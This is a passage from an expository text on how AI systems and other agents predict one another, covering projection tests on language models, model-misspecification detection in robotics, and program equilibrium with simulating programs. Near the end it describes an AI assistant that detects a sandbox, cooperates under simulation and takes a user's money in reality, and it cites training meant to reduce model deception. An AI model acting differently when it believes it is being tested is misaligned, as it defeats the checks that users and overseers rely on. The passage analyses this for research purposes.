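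Mistakes that a model's predictions share with its own choices would be better evidence that it assumes others are like itself than sensible answers they share. Suppose one model has an odd preference for round numbers and another doesn't. If the first also overestimates how often people choose round numbers, and the second doesn't, the first model's own preference is probably affecting its predictions. The comparison between models is important because people might like round numbers too. Krueger and Clement's method similarly tests whether people's errors, and not just their estimates, vary with their own answers.

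Even then, a model's choices could match its predictions of people because it had adopted what it thought people wanted. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models about choices people had made between two invented currencies, then offered the models a choice of their own. In one experiment, people had taken 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. They may only have wanted the larger number, but ChatGPT-4o interpreted the choice every time as a preference for Tenits, and the models then favoured a safe option that paid in Tenits. The effect was almost as large as when people did prefer one currency (0.72 against 0.82 standard deviations), though it shrank as copying people became more expensive.

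To test whether a model's preferences influence its predictions, an experimenter could change the preferences and see whether the predictions change too. For example, one could train a model to take more risks and then ask it about the same people again. If it now expects them to take more risks, its own preferences are probably involved. The training examples would have to avoid suggesting anything about how people behave, or the model might just learn that people like risk. Researchers can't easily change a person's preferences, but they can check whether a preference shown in one task predicts that person's guesses in another. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) did this and found that people who gave more away expected an AI system to be more generous in a different task.

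These tests need an accurate measure of what the model itself would choose, and asking it isn't a reliable way to find out. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared how altruistic 24 models said they were with how often they made the altruistic choice. The correlation across models was 0.36, which was too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The average self-rating was equivalent to 78%, and the models chose altruistically 66% of the time, but these figures are on different scales, so the gap between them means little.

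*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that models describe themselves in generic terms. One of its questions describes two situations and asks the model in which it would be more likely to take a certain action. The study also tries a more literal form of simulation, in which a second model turns a description of a situation into 25 scripts, the model under test plays through each one twice, and a third model counts how often the tested model took the action. A test for projection would do better to measure a model's choices this way than to use its description of itself.

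Models may also be worse at keeping track of their own knowledge than of others'. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) put models in a team game where the right move depends on who knows what. Models that didn't reason at length before answering got 53% right when the move depended on their own knowledge and 89% when it depended on a teammate's. For models that did reason at length, the figures were 92% and 98%. When some of the weaker models were simply asked questions about the scenario, they were right about their own knowledge 62% of the time and about the teammate's 95%.

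This is some evidence against the idea that a model understands others by first looking at itself, since the weaker models were better at the supposedly harder task of understanding others. It is weaker evidence against simulation in general, because an agent can run its own decision procedure on someone else's beliefs without being able to report its own beliefs, just as most people can catch a ball without being able to say how.

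Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity when it decides for itself and when it predicts another agent in the same situation. If the model predicts others by simulation, much of this activity should be the same in both cases. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) tries to increase this similarity through training. The researchers ran the model on a prompt about itself and a matching prompt about somebody else, measured how much its internal activity differed, and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. They trained with five random seeds and tested each resulting model on 250 examples of a scenario in which it could deceive someone.

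The experiment was designed to reduce deception, not to find out how models predict people. Its training creates an overlap, so it can't show that a model without that training has one or uses it. Too much overlap could also make predictions worse. To predict what Vicki will do, a model has to represent her belief about the violin separately from its own. Training that brought the two together could produce the bias that the violin task measures.

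Finding the same representation in both cases would not show that the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether models gamble differently after a gain or loss that is final than after one that exists only on paper. It found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the two cases and at first seemed to predict how much the model would bet. But across matched pairs of prompts, differences in the strength of the pattern were almost unrelated to differences in the bets, with a correlation of 0.07, so there was no sign that the representation influenced the model's choices. To test for simulation, researchers could alter the shared activity directly and see whether the model's own choices and its predictions of others change in the same way.

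## Finding out that the model is wrong and correcting it

A simulator that assumes others are like itself has no sign that its model is wrong until the target does something unexpected. It then has to decide whether the prediction failed by chance or because the model is wrong. A sensible order is to record each prediction before the target acts, compare the predictions with a forecast based on the target's past behavior, work out which input is wrong, and then choose a remedy.

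Recording predictions before seeing the choices is important because a simulator can explain almost any choice afterwards. The first hunter explained the maximin hunter's hare choices after seeing them, by lowering the belief it attributed to that hunter. The lower belief fitted those choices but not the next one.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the simulator at the junction uses a speed weight of 0.6 for the target. The fast route is then worth 6.8 to the target and the slow route 6.0, so at each meeting the simulator gives the fast route a probability of 0.982 and the slow route 0.018. Over five meetings, the target goes slow, slow, fast, slow, slow. The simulator's score is the product of the probabilities it gave to those choices, which is 0.018⁴ × 0.982, or about 0.0000001.

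For comparison, a forecaster that only counts past choices, starting from one imaginary choice of each route, gives the five observed choices probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 3/5 and 2/3, which multiply to 0.033. The simulator did far worse, even though it uses the scores of both routes and a theory of what the target wants.

This comparison shows which forecast is better, but both could be wrong. Bayes' rule has the same limitation because it only compares the listed candidates. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) therefore tests one hypothesis by itself. Its algorithm generates artificial action sequences from the hypothesis, scores them, and checks whether the real sequence's score is unusual by comparison. If the simulator's model of the target at the junction were right, the target would go slow at least four times out of five in only about one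 run in two million, so the simulator should reject the model.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. The agents followed random sequences of probabilities and didn't react to each other. With most scoring methods, the algorithm judged the hypothesis correctly nearly all the time. But it usually missed wrong hypotheses when the score compared only how often the agent took each action overall, because the true and predicted frequencies averaged out to the same values. A simulator should therefore score each prediction against what the agent did in that particular situation.

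The test worked less well on agents that adapt to what others do. A wrong hypothesis about such an agent may differ from the truth only in situations that never come up, in which case watching the agent won't reveal the error. Detection improved when the other player chose its actions at random, because more of those situations then came up. However, a robot that tests an agent this way, by entering the junction at random, will sometimes lose 11.

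### Telling the four errors apart

A failed test doesn't show which input was wrong, but the four errors tend to leave different patterns, and the simulator can change or check something for each.

| Wrong input | How it shows | Observation that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The target never takes the predicted option, however valuable it becomes | Check whether the option is open to the target, or make it available |
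| Beliefs | Predictions fail when the target has seen something other than what the simulator supposes | Show the target the fact in question and offer the same choice again |
| Objective | A well-informed target responds to changes in payoffs, but switches at a different point from the one predicted | Change one payoff at a time and find where the choice switches |
| Procedure | A well-informed target ignores a change that should matter to it, or chooses differently when the same problem is easier | Keep the facts and payoffs the same, and simplify the problem or point out the better option |

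The rows are also in a good order for running the checks. If the partner goes after hares every morning, the first hunter should begin by checking the partner's spear, since we can't learn anything from changing the payoffs if the partner is unable to hunt stag. If the spear is fine, the first hunter can promise to hunt stag. A partner who then switches to stag had only doubted that the first hunter would join it. If the partner believed the promise and still goes after hares, the model is wrong about its objective or its decision procedure. The mushrooms from the section on inferring goals can then be used to distinguish a maximin hunter from one who wants to finish ahead.

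The checks in the last two rows are less reliable than those in the first two. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some combinations of objective and procedure produce the same behaviour in every situation, so these checks work only if the simulator has a short list of plausible procedures. Two inputs can also be wrong at once, and then correcting only one may not improve the predictions.

### When the target looks careless

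Before it concludes that an input is wrong, the simulator has to consider that the target may simply make mistakes. The Boltzmann rule from the section on inferring goals, also known as the noisy-choice model, allows for this. With two options, the probability of the slow route is:

P(slow) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (value of fast − value of slow)))

The figure of 0.98 above came from this formula with a β of 5. Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient and interpret a low value as a sign that the agent is careless or irrational. But a competent person will also look irrational to a robot that is wrong about what they are trying to do. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, and has the robot estimate β from what the person does.

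The five meetings at the junction show why the reading matters.

| Explanation of the target's choices | Probability of the slow route | Probability of the five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Speed weight 0.6, β = 5 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
| Speed weight 0.6, β = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| Random choice (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| Speed weight 0.5, β = 5 | 0.92 | 0.055 |

If the simulator keeps the weight at 0.6, lowering β from 5 to 0.5 makes the data about 150,000 times more probable, so it might conclude that the target wants speed but is bad at choosing. But that explanation gives the data a lower probability than either a coin toss or counting, which gives 0.033. A model of the target with a weight of 0.5 and careful choices gives the data a higher probability than any of these.

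Carelessness can make the better option less likely in this model, but never less likely than the worse one, so a careless target with a weight of 0.6 would still take the fast route at least half the time. Five choices are too few to rule out carelessness, because a target choosing at random would have a 19% chance of going slow four or more times. If the target went slow on 16 of 20 occasions, the chance of at least that many slow choices at random would be 0.6%. A low β with errors that all go in the same direction is therefore a sign that the simulator has the target's objective wrong.

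Fisac and colleagues tested their idea with recordings of 48 walks across a room by 16 people, and a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past them. In one set-up, the person walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. A robot that estimated β as it flew stayed farther from the person than robots with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, because its estimate fell when the person left the predicted path and its predictions then spread over more of the room. It also arrived sooner than the other two. In another set-up, the person walked to a destination that wasn't on the robot's list. All three robots kept similar distances from the person, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

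If someone is avoiding a spill, the robot is right about their destination but wrong about which paths are open, whereas if they are heading for an unlisted destination, the robot hasn't considered their goal. β falls in both cases, so the simulator can infer from the drop that something is wrong, but not which row of the diagnostic table applies.

### Checking every candidate at once

The simulator can estimate β separately for each candidate objective. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses these estimates to detect when the true objective isn't among the candidates. If β is low even for the best candidate, that suggests none of them is right. In one version of the method, the robot stops and asks the person for clarification when the most probable β is below a set threshold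 for every candidate.

The comparison is fair only if the candidates' weights are on the same scale. Doubling every weight in an objective and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a low β could result from large weights alone. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by giving every set of weights the same length. At the junction, the weights on speed and care always add up to 1, which has roughly the same effect.

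In one experiment, a robot arm carried a cup from a shelf to a table. It could represent three things a person might care about, which were moving smoothly and efficiently, staying close to the table, and staying away from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to show it what they wanted. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective from 10 of the 12 demonstrations, with a high β, meaning that the objective explained the person's movements well. When they kept the cup away from their own body, which the robot couldn't represent as an objective, β was low for every candidate.

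The method failed when a listed objective happened to fit the demonstrations. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also steered well clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Demonstrations from people who took the shortest path past the laptop didn't have this effect.

There was also a false alarm when people demonstrated staying close to the table. The robot's formula for this objective added up the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal movement was to drop straight to the tabletop and slide along it. People lowered the cup gradually, which made their demonstrations look careless, although they had understood the task and the objective was on the robot's list. The robot could identify the objective from all twelve demonstrations together.

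Bobu and colleagues then had 12 other people push the arm while it moved to correct its path. One version of the robot learned from every push as if one of its candidate objectives explained it. The other learned less from pushes that its candidates explained badly. The two did equally well when people were correcting something the robot could represent. When people were correcting something it couldn't represent, the second version ended up significantly closer to the right behaviour (*p* = 0.001), and people noticed fewer unwanted changes. But they didn't rate it significantly better at understanding what they wanted. Detecting that an objective is missing keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but doesn't teach it the missing objective.

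### Adding objectives, and what a prior must include

The simulator can try to correct the model by adding candidates to its list, but different additions can fit the same choices. In the junction example, adding a weight of 0.5 raised the probability of the data from 0.016 to 0.055. Suppose instead that the target does have a weight of 0.6, but the fast route drains its battery, which subtracts 1 point from that route's value. The slow route is then worth 0.2 more than the fast one, and with a β of 5 the five choices have a probability of 0.077. To separate the two explanations, the simulator needs to observe the target somewhere the fast route doesn't use the battery. It should also score any new candidate on new choices, because it picked that candidate to fit the old ones.

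Giving a simulator a longer list of objectives also makes a missing one harder to detect, because some objective on the list is more likely to explain any given choice fairly well. Bobu and colleagues expect that the only solution is to collect much more data, until no single candidate can explain all of it.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), a classic paper in game theory, gives a condition under which players learn to predict each other. The players repeat a game without end, start with beliefs about each other's strategies, and update them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players will eventually predict the future course of the game accurately. If they also know their own payoffs and maximise them, they end up playing a Nash equilibrium.

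In the simplest case, "compatible" means that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other has chosen. An earlier two-player version of *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* calls this a grain of truth. The general condition is absolute continuity, which *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) explains as the requirement that a player's beliefs give positive probability to any event that has a positive chance of happening.

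It's easy to see why a grain is enough. If a simulator gives the true strategy a prior probability of ε, then for any sequence of actions:

P(sequence according to the simulator) ≥ ε × P(sequence according to the truth)

If the simulator starts by giving the true model a probability ε of 0.01, the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of choices is always at least a hundredth of the true probability, however long the sequence gets. The simulator can't keep making bad predictions indefinitely, because the errors would multiply and push its probability below that limit. If ε is zero, there is no such limit, and Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of the true model above zero.

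In the fork example from the section on inferring goals, the simulator became convinced that the target had goal A, but the target had a third goal and went left 60% of the time. If the simulator had given that third goal a prior probability of 0.01 and split the rest between A and B, then after 60 left turns in 100 it would have favoured the true goal over A by about 700 to 1.

A hypothesis close to the true one is also enough. A simulator that spreads its belief smoothly over all speed weights from 0 to 1 gives no single weight a positive probability, but it still learns to predict well, because weights close to the true one make nearly the same predictions. But if the agent cares about its battery, no speed weight will predict its choices correctly in every situation.

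It also guarantees only accurate prediction of what will happen, not knowledge of what the target wants. If two robots always meet at the same junction, the simulator can predict the target perfectly without ever learning what the target would do at another junction. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, add that the condition is mild when a game has a fixed number of rounds but much stronger when the game never ends, because the condition then covers events that nobody could observe in finite time.

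When both players are learning about each other, the condition may be impossible to meet. Albrecht and colleagues cite work by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, showing that in certain games players can't predict correctly while also playing optimally given their predictions. Each player's learning changes what the other has to predict. In any game, a simulator can't check in advance that its prior includes the truth, so it still needs a test that can reject every candidate.

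### Falling back on the record, or asking

A longer list takes time to build, and the simulator has to act in the meantime. The quickest repair is to give the record more weight, as de Weerd's agents do when they lose confidence in a simulation that keeps failing. This takes almost no effort and requires no diagnosis, but it may stop working when roadworks change the scores.

The simulator could instead ask the target what it wants. One answer can replace many observations, and the target may mention things that aren't on the list, such as a battery. But asking interrupts the target, an opponent may lie, and even a friendly target may describe itself inaccurately.

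A truthful answer may also not be enough to act on. Suppose the simulator considers weights of 0.5 and 0.6 and β values of 0.5 and 5, and starts with all four combinations equally likely. After the five meetings, it assigns a probability of 0.86 to a weight of 0.5 and a probability of 0.28 to the target taking the fast route next time. It should yield, because the second probability is above the threshold of 0.21. If the target now truthfully says that its weight is 0.5, the probability of the fast route falls only to 0.24, because the simulator still doesn't know how reliably the target chooses. It should therefore still yield. More meetings, or having the target signal its route, would help more than a better account of the target's values.

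### Practising with varied partners

Designers can also prepare an agent before it meets any partners, so that it depends less on a correct model of each one. Arbitrary conventions, like the clockwise rule that self-play agents learned in *Overcooked*, can cause trouble. A training method called other-play removes such conventions by shuffling the game's interchangeable parts.

Suppose two robots have to meet in one of ten loading bays without communicating. Nine bays are identical, and the robots score 10 if they choose the same one. The tenth is smaller, and meeting there scores 9. Robots trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 10 every time. But robots from separate training runs will usually have settled on different bays, so they score an average of only 1.1 together. A training method called other-play randomly relabels the nine identical bays for each partner,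 so the robots can't rely on a habit like "always choose the third bay". They learn to go to the small bay, the only one that stands out, and score 9 with any partner trained the same way. Other-play only helps with differences that come from interchangeable parts, and the designers have to know which parts are interchangeable.

Fictitious co-play (FCP), the method used to train the agent that ruined the tomato soup, trains a learner with a pool of partners that includes both finished self-play agents and earlier, half-trained versions of them. The learner therefore meets beginners and experts who follow different conventions. This variety requires training the whole pool first.

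Some systems learn to recognise the kind of partner they have and adjust to it. Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to summarise a partner's behaviour using only what the agent can see. They cut two pieces from the record of each game and train the network to produce similar summaries for pieces from the same game and different ones for pieces from different games. They report an improvement of at least 28% in cooperative and competitive tasks. The agent is trained to do well on average against a fixed set of partner policies, so training does not directly reward it for coping with a partner outside that set.

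Unfamiliar partners were still a problem in 2026. Every method in the MIX study did worse against them. The *Overcooked* agent had practised with varied partners and kitchens, but the people it played with all shared its score.

### Limiting what a wrong model can cost

If no model survives testing, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest falling back on a default such as the maximin strategy. At the junction this means yielding, which earns 1 whatever the target does. The restricted Nash response, a method from research on poker, lets the player trust a model partially. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most, then finds the best strategy against that mixture.

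In de Weerd and colleagues' example, a zero-order agent expects its opponent to play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Its best reply is paper, but an opponent who predicted this would play scissors and win every time. The restricted Nash response instead depends on how far the agent trusts its model.

| Trust in the model (*p*) | Strategy | Average payoff if the model is right | Average payoff against the worst opponent |
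|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Each option equally often | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.83 | Always paper | 0.30 | −1 |

The middle strategy keeps more than half of the possible gain while risking a third of the possible loss. The junction has no useful middle strategy. If the model gives the slow route a probability of 0.92, the simulator should go when its trust in the model is above 0.85 and yield otherwise. In both cases, the method doesn't specify how to set *p*. A simulator could base it on how well its recorded predictions have scored, but a good score in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones.

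Safe exploitation is stricter. The player works out how much it can guarantee itself on average against any opponent, and risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it above that amount. In poker, an opponent who folds an unbeatable hand gives the player such a gain. The player can then risk the expected value of that gain by acting on its model of the opponent, and still do no worse on average than if it had played safe throughout. Many situations offer no such gains. Random play in rock-paper-scissors earns zero on average against every opponent, and yielding at the junction earns 1 on either route. A robot that followed this rule would yield at every meeting and give up 3 points each time the target took the slow route.

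## Predicting other AI systems, including copies

A simulator that can only watch its target has to estimate what the target wants and how it decides. An AI system predicting another AI system, its peer, sometimes has more information. The peer may be an exact copy that runs the same program, or a different system built in a similar way. The simulator's own choice is strong evidence of what a copy will choose in the same situation, and weaker evidence of what a similar system will choose. If the peer's program is available, the simulator can run it to see what it does, and doesn't need to use its own choice as evidence.

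### Exact copies

People seldom meet anyone similar enough to themselves to settle the dispute about twins from the section on epistemic game theory. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld remarked that it is hard to tell how alike even two brothers are. Such similarity is common in software, since anyone can start two copies of a language model and have them play a game.

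Two copies of a program that makes no random choices produce the same output when they receive the same input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such copies either both cooperate or both defect. Neither copy has to model the other, because its own decision is also the correct prediction of the other's decision.

However, copies often receive different inputs. In the formula from the first section, they share the decision procedure *D*, but the options, beliefs and objective may all come from the input. Suppose both robots at the junction run the same program, but an operator has set the speed weight to 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other, so one takes the fast route and the other takes the slow route. To predict the other robot, the simulator has to rerun the program with that robot's weight. Similarly, two copies of a language model may have different instructions. For example, one may be told to maximise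 its own payoff and the other to maximise the total. Even with the same instructions, one copy may be selling and the other buying.

Two copies of a language model can also act differently on the same input, because they have the same probabilities for each word but usually draw the word at random. If each cooperates with probability 0.9 and they draw independently, their actions match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A copy that already knows the probability is 0.9 learns nothing about the other's draw from its own. If it doesn't know the probability, it can treat its own draw as one observation of their shared tendency, which is how Dawes thought people should treat their own choices.

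With the earlier payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 and 0 if only one defects), two copies that both cooperate with probability *x* can each expect:

2*x*² + 3*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)² = 1 + *x*

A designer who writes one program for both copies should therefore set *x* to 1. The dispute about the twins also applies to whether a copy that is already running should reason the same way.

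### Similar systems

If the peer is only similar, the simulator needs to know how often the two choose alike. In the earlier example, Ann needed the probability of a match in that particular game to be above 0.75 before she would cooperate. Similar code doesn't guarantee a high probability, because two programs that differ only by a minus sign can have opposite objectives.

Similarity can also support cooperation when agents are told how similar they are, an idea that Oesterheld and colleagues developed in 2023 as similarity-based cooperative equilibrium. Suppose two companies each supply an agent for a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and a third party measures how different the agents are and gives both the result. Each agent cooperates if the difference is small and defects otherwise. If one company swaps in an agent that always defects, the measured difference rises and the other agent defects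 too. The company's choice of agent affects the other agent's action through the measurement, so cooperation doesn't require anyone to treat their own choice as evidence about another's.

The measurement must be accurate enough to make defecting unprofitable. Let *r* be the probability that it flags a defector as different, and *f* the probability that it wrongly flags two agents that both follow the rule. A defector earns 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 3 − 2*r*. An agent that follows the rule earns 2(1 − *f*) + *f*, or 2 − *f*. Defecting is therefore unprofitable if *r* is above (1 + *f*)/2. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the measurement must catch more than 55% of defectors. A general similarity score could easily miss this threshold, because an agent altered to defect only in this game would look almost the same everywhere else.

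### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program with this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs then cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1. (R. Preston McAfee had described such a program in 1984, and others found it again before Tennenholtz.)

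Tennenholtz's second theorem extends this to other games. For each player, there is a payoff that the others can hold that player down to if they all try. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least this much is the result of some program equilibrium. In the earlier game, where Ann and Bob pay into a shared fund, they can support the outcome in which Ann contributes $10 and Bob $4 by submitting the same program. It contributes $10 for Ann or $4 for Bob if the other player's program is identical, and nothing otherwise. If Bob submits this program, Ann gets $10.50 by submitting it too and at most $10 by submitting a different one.

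The 77 outcomes that could be subjective belief equilibria in that game are also possible in program equilibrium. The earlier model required Ann to believe that Bob's choice would depend on hers, whereas here the output of Bob's program does depend on Ann's program, which can check this by reading Bob's code. The example also shows that two exact copies can contribute different amounts, because each copy's contribution depends on which player it represents.

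The weakness of these programs is that they compare text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the cooperating program would defect against a version of itself with one extra comment in the code. Programs written separately by two people with the same idea would almost certainly fail to cooperate. Looser comparisons of text can be worse. As Oesterheld remembered it, programs in an early tournament searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

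Some programs look for a proof about what the opponent will do. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, although the reasoning seems circular because each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so it would be true that both cooperate. The programs can prove this "if provable, then true" claim themselves. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if one can prove that a statement is true if provable, then one can prove the statement. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and both programs find it.

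Andrew Critch showed that this still works if the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. Extra spaces and comments no longer matter. But few real programs are simple enough to prove much about, and large neural networks are especially hard to prove things about.

### Running the opponent

A program can also run its opponent and copy what it does. This fails when two such programs meet, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever returns an answer. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem with a small change:

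1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do whatever it does.

When two copies meet, each run has a probability *e* of ending the chain by returning "cooperate". The probability that the chain goes past *n* runs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of runs, including the original, is 1/*e*. If *e* is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chain goes past 100 runs less than 1% of the time. Each earlier run copies the answer of the run after it, so the program that is actually playing also cooperates.

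Now suppose the opponent always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *e* and otherwise copies the defection, so the defector's expected payoff is:

3*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*

This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if *e* is below one half. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If an opponent cooperates with probability *x* whenever it runs, the program cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*. The opponent's payoff is then 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*x*, which rises with *x* if *e* is below one half.

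| Value of *e* | Average runs when two copies meet | Payoff to an opponent that always defects | Payoff to Oesterheld's program against that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

A small *e* therefore gives better protection but takes more computation. The limit of one half depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 4. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*e*, so *e* can be as high as two thirds.

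Unlike the simulators in earlier sections, this program makes no assumptions about its target, because it runs the target's own decision procedure, with whatever objective the target has. In an earlier example, Ann got nothing because she was wrong about what Bob wanted. She would have got 0.99 against a Bob who always defects if she could have submitted Oesterheld's program with an *e* of 0.01.

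A language model's "program" has to include more than its code. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest treating a model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, starting prompt, and settings such as how randomly it picks words. Running the same model with the wrong prompt is therefore an example of the mistake about copies described above.

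Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that use other methods, if they would cooperate with it. His 2022 note shows that it cooperates with the proof-based program above, and that each is a best response to the other. The program that looks for identical text cooperates with neither. PrudentBot, another proof-based program, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects with at least some probability θ. Oesterheld's program defects against such a program with probability 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0.05 and θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects because 0.95 is below the threshold.

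PrudentBot's extra condition addresses a weakness. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, when it could defect and get 3. In the interview, Oesterheld was not sure how bad this is. An opponent that always cooperates might be a trap, because its author might have chosen at random between that program and a second one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that defects against the first would then score higher if it faced the first, but lower if it faced the second. But many entries in actual tournaments are just badly written, so a program that defects against unconditional cooperators would probably do better there.

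Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In other two-player games, one can similarly turn a repeated-game strategy that depends only on the last move into a program for a single round. With three players, the number of simulations can grow quickly, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. If a program simulates each of its two opponents with probability 1 − *e*, each run starts an average of 2 − 2*e* more simulations. With an *e* of 0.05, that average is 1.9, and there would be about 600 simulations at the tenth level.

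### When simulation costs something

In program equilibrium, both sides can read each other's code for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a case where only one side can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. In its example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split. If the company has instructed it to defect, it takes everything. Alice can first pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out which it will do.

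| Payoffs in thousands of dollars (Alice, company) | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it, then trusts it only if it cooperates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice couldn't simulate the assistant (the last row), the company would have it defect whenever she trusted it, so she would walk away and both would get nothing. Simulation adds a second kind of equilibrium. Alice can't simulate every time, because the assistant would then always cooperate and she would be wasting money on simulation. She can't always trust it either, because it would then defect. So both randomise, with probabilities that leave the other no better option.

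Let *d* be the probability that the assistant defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 25 − 125*d* if she trusts it blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates it, and these are equal when *d* is 0.07. The company gets 25 if the assistant cooperates. If the assistant defects, the company gets 150 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, so cooperating and defecting are worth the same on average when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. Alice then expects $16,250 and the company $25,000, where before they had nothing.

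Lowering the cost of simulation doesn't change how often Alice simulates, because that probability depends on the company's payoffs, which haven't changed. At a cost of $1,000, she still simulates five times in six, but the assistant defects only 1% of the time and her expected gain rises to $23,750. If simulation costs more than $20,000, she does better to walk away. Even when simulation is cheap, walking away remains an equilibrium if the company is likely enough to defect, so being able to simulate makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

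Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could first commit to an action that the other would see. Excluding games with certain ties in the payoffs, allowing simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

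Outside such games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense. In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain. If you win by guessing the number I have chosen, I don't want you to be able to simulate me. The ability to simulate can also hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and optional.

| Payoffs (simulator, simulated player) | Simulated player chooses L | Simulated player chooses R |
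|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated player chooses L, which gives it more than R whatever the simulator does. The simulator responds with D and gets 2. But if the simulator is going to run the other player and respond to what it finds, the simulated player can influence that response through its own choice. Choosing L leads to D and gives the simulated player 1, while choosing R leads to U and gives it 2. The simulated player therefore chooses R, and the simulator gets only 1.

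Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, two partners could start a business that earns each of them 100. The first partner would then protect their share with a password. The second has almost no chance of guessing it, and a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the second partner can simulate the choice of password, they can easily steal the money, so the first refuses to start the business. Others may therefore profit from working with an agent only if they can't predict some of its choices.

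All these results assume that the simulation reveals exactly what the agent will do, including the outcome of any random choice. That assumption fails if the company hands over false source code or changes the program afterwards. It also fails if the assistant can tell that it is in a sandbox and act on that knowledge, because it would then cooperate in the simulation and take Alice's money in reality.

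### Simulations inside simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* uses an agent's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Suppose two AI agents are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a device first shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. If the simulated agents see no simulation of their own, the real agents still defect, because they know from having watched a simulation that they are real and that nothing further depends on their choices.

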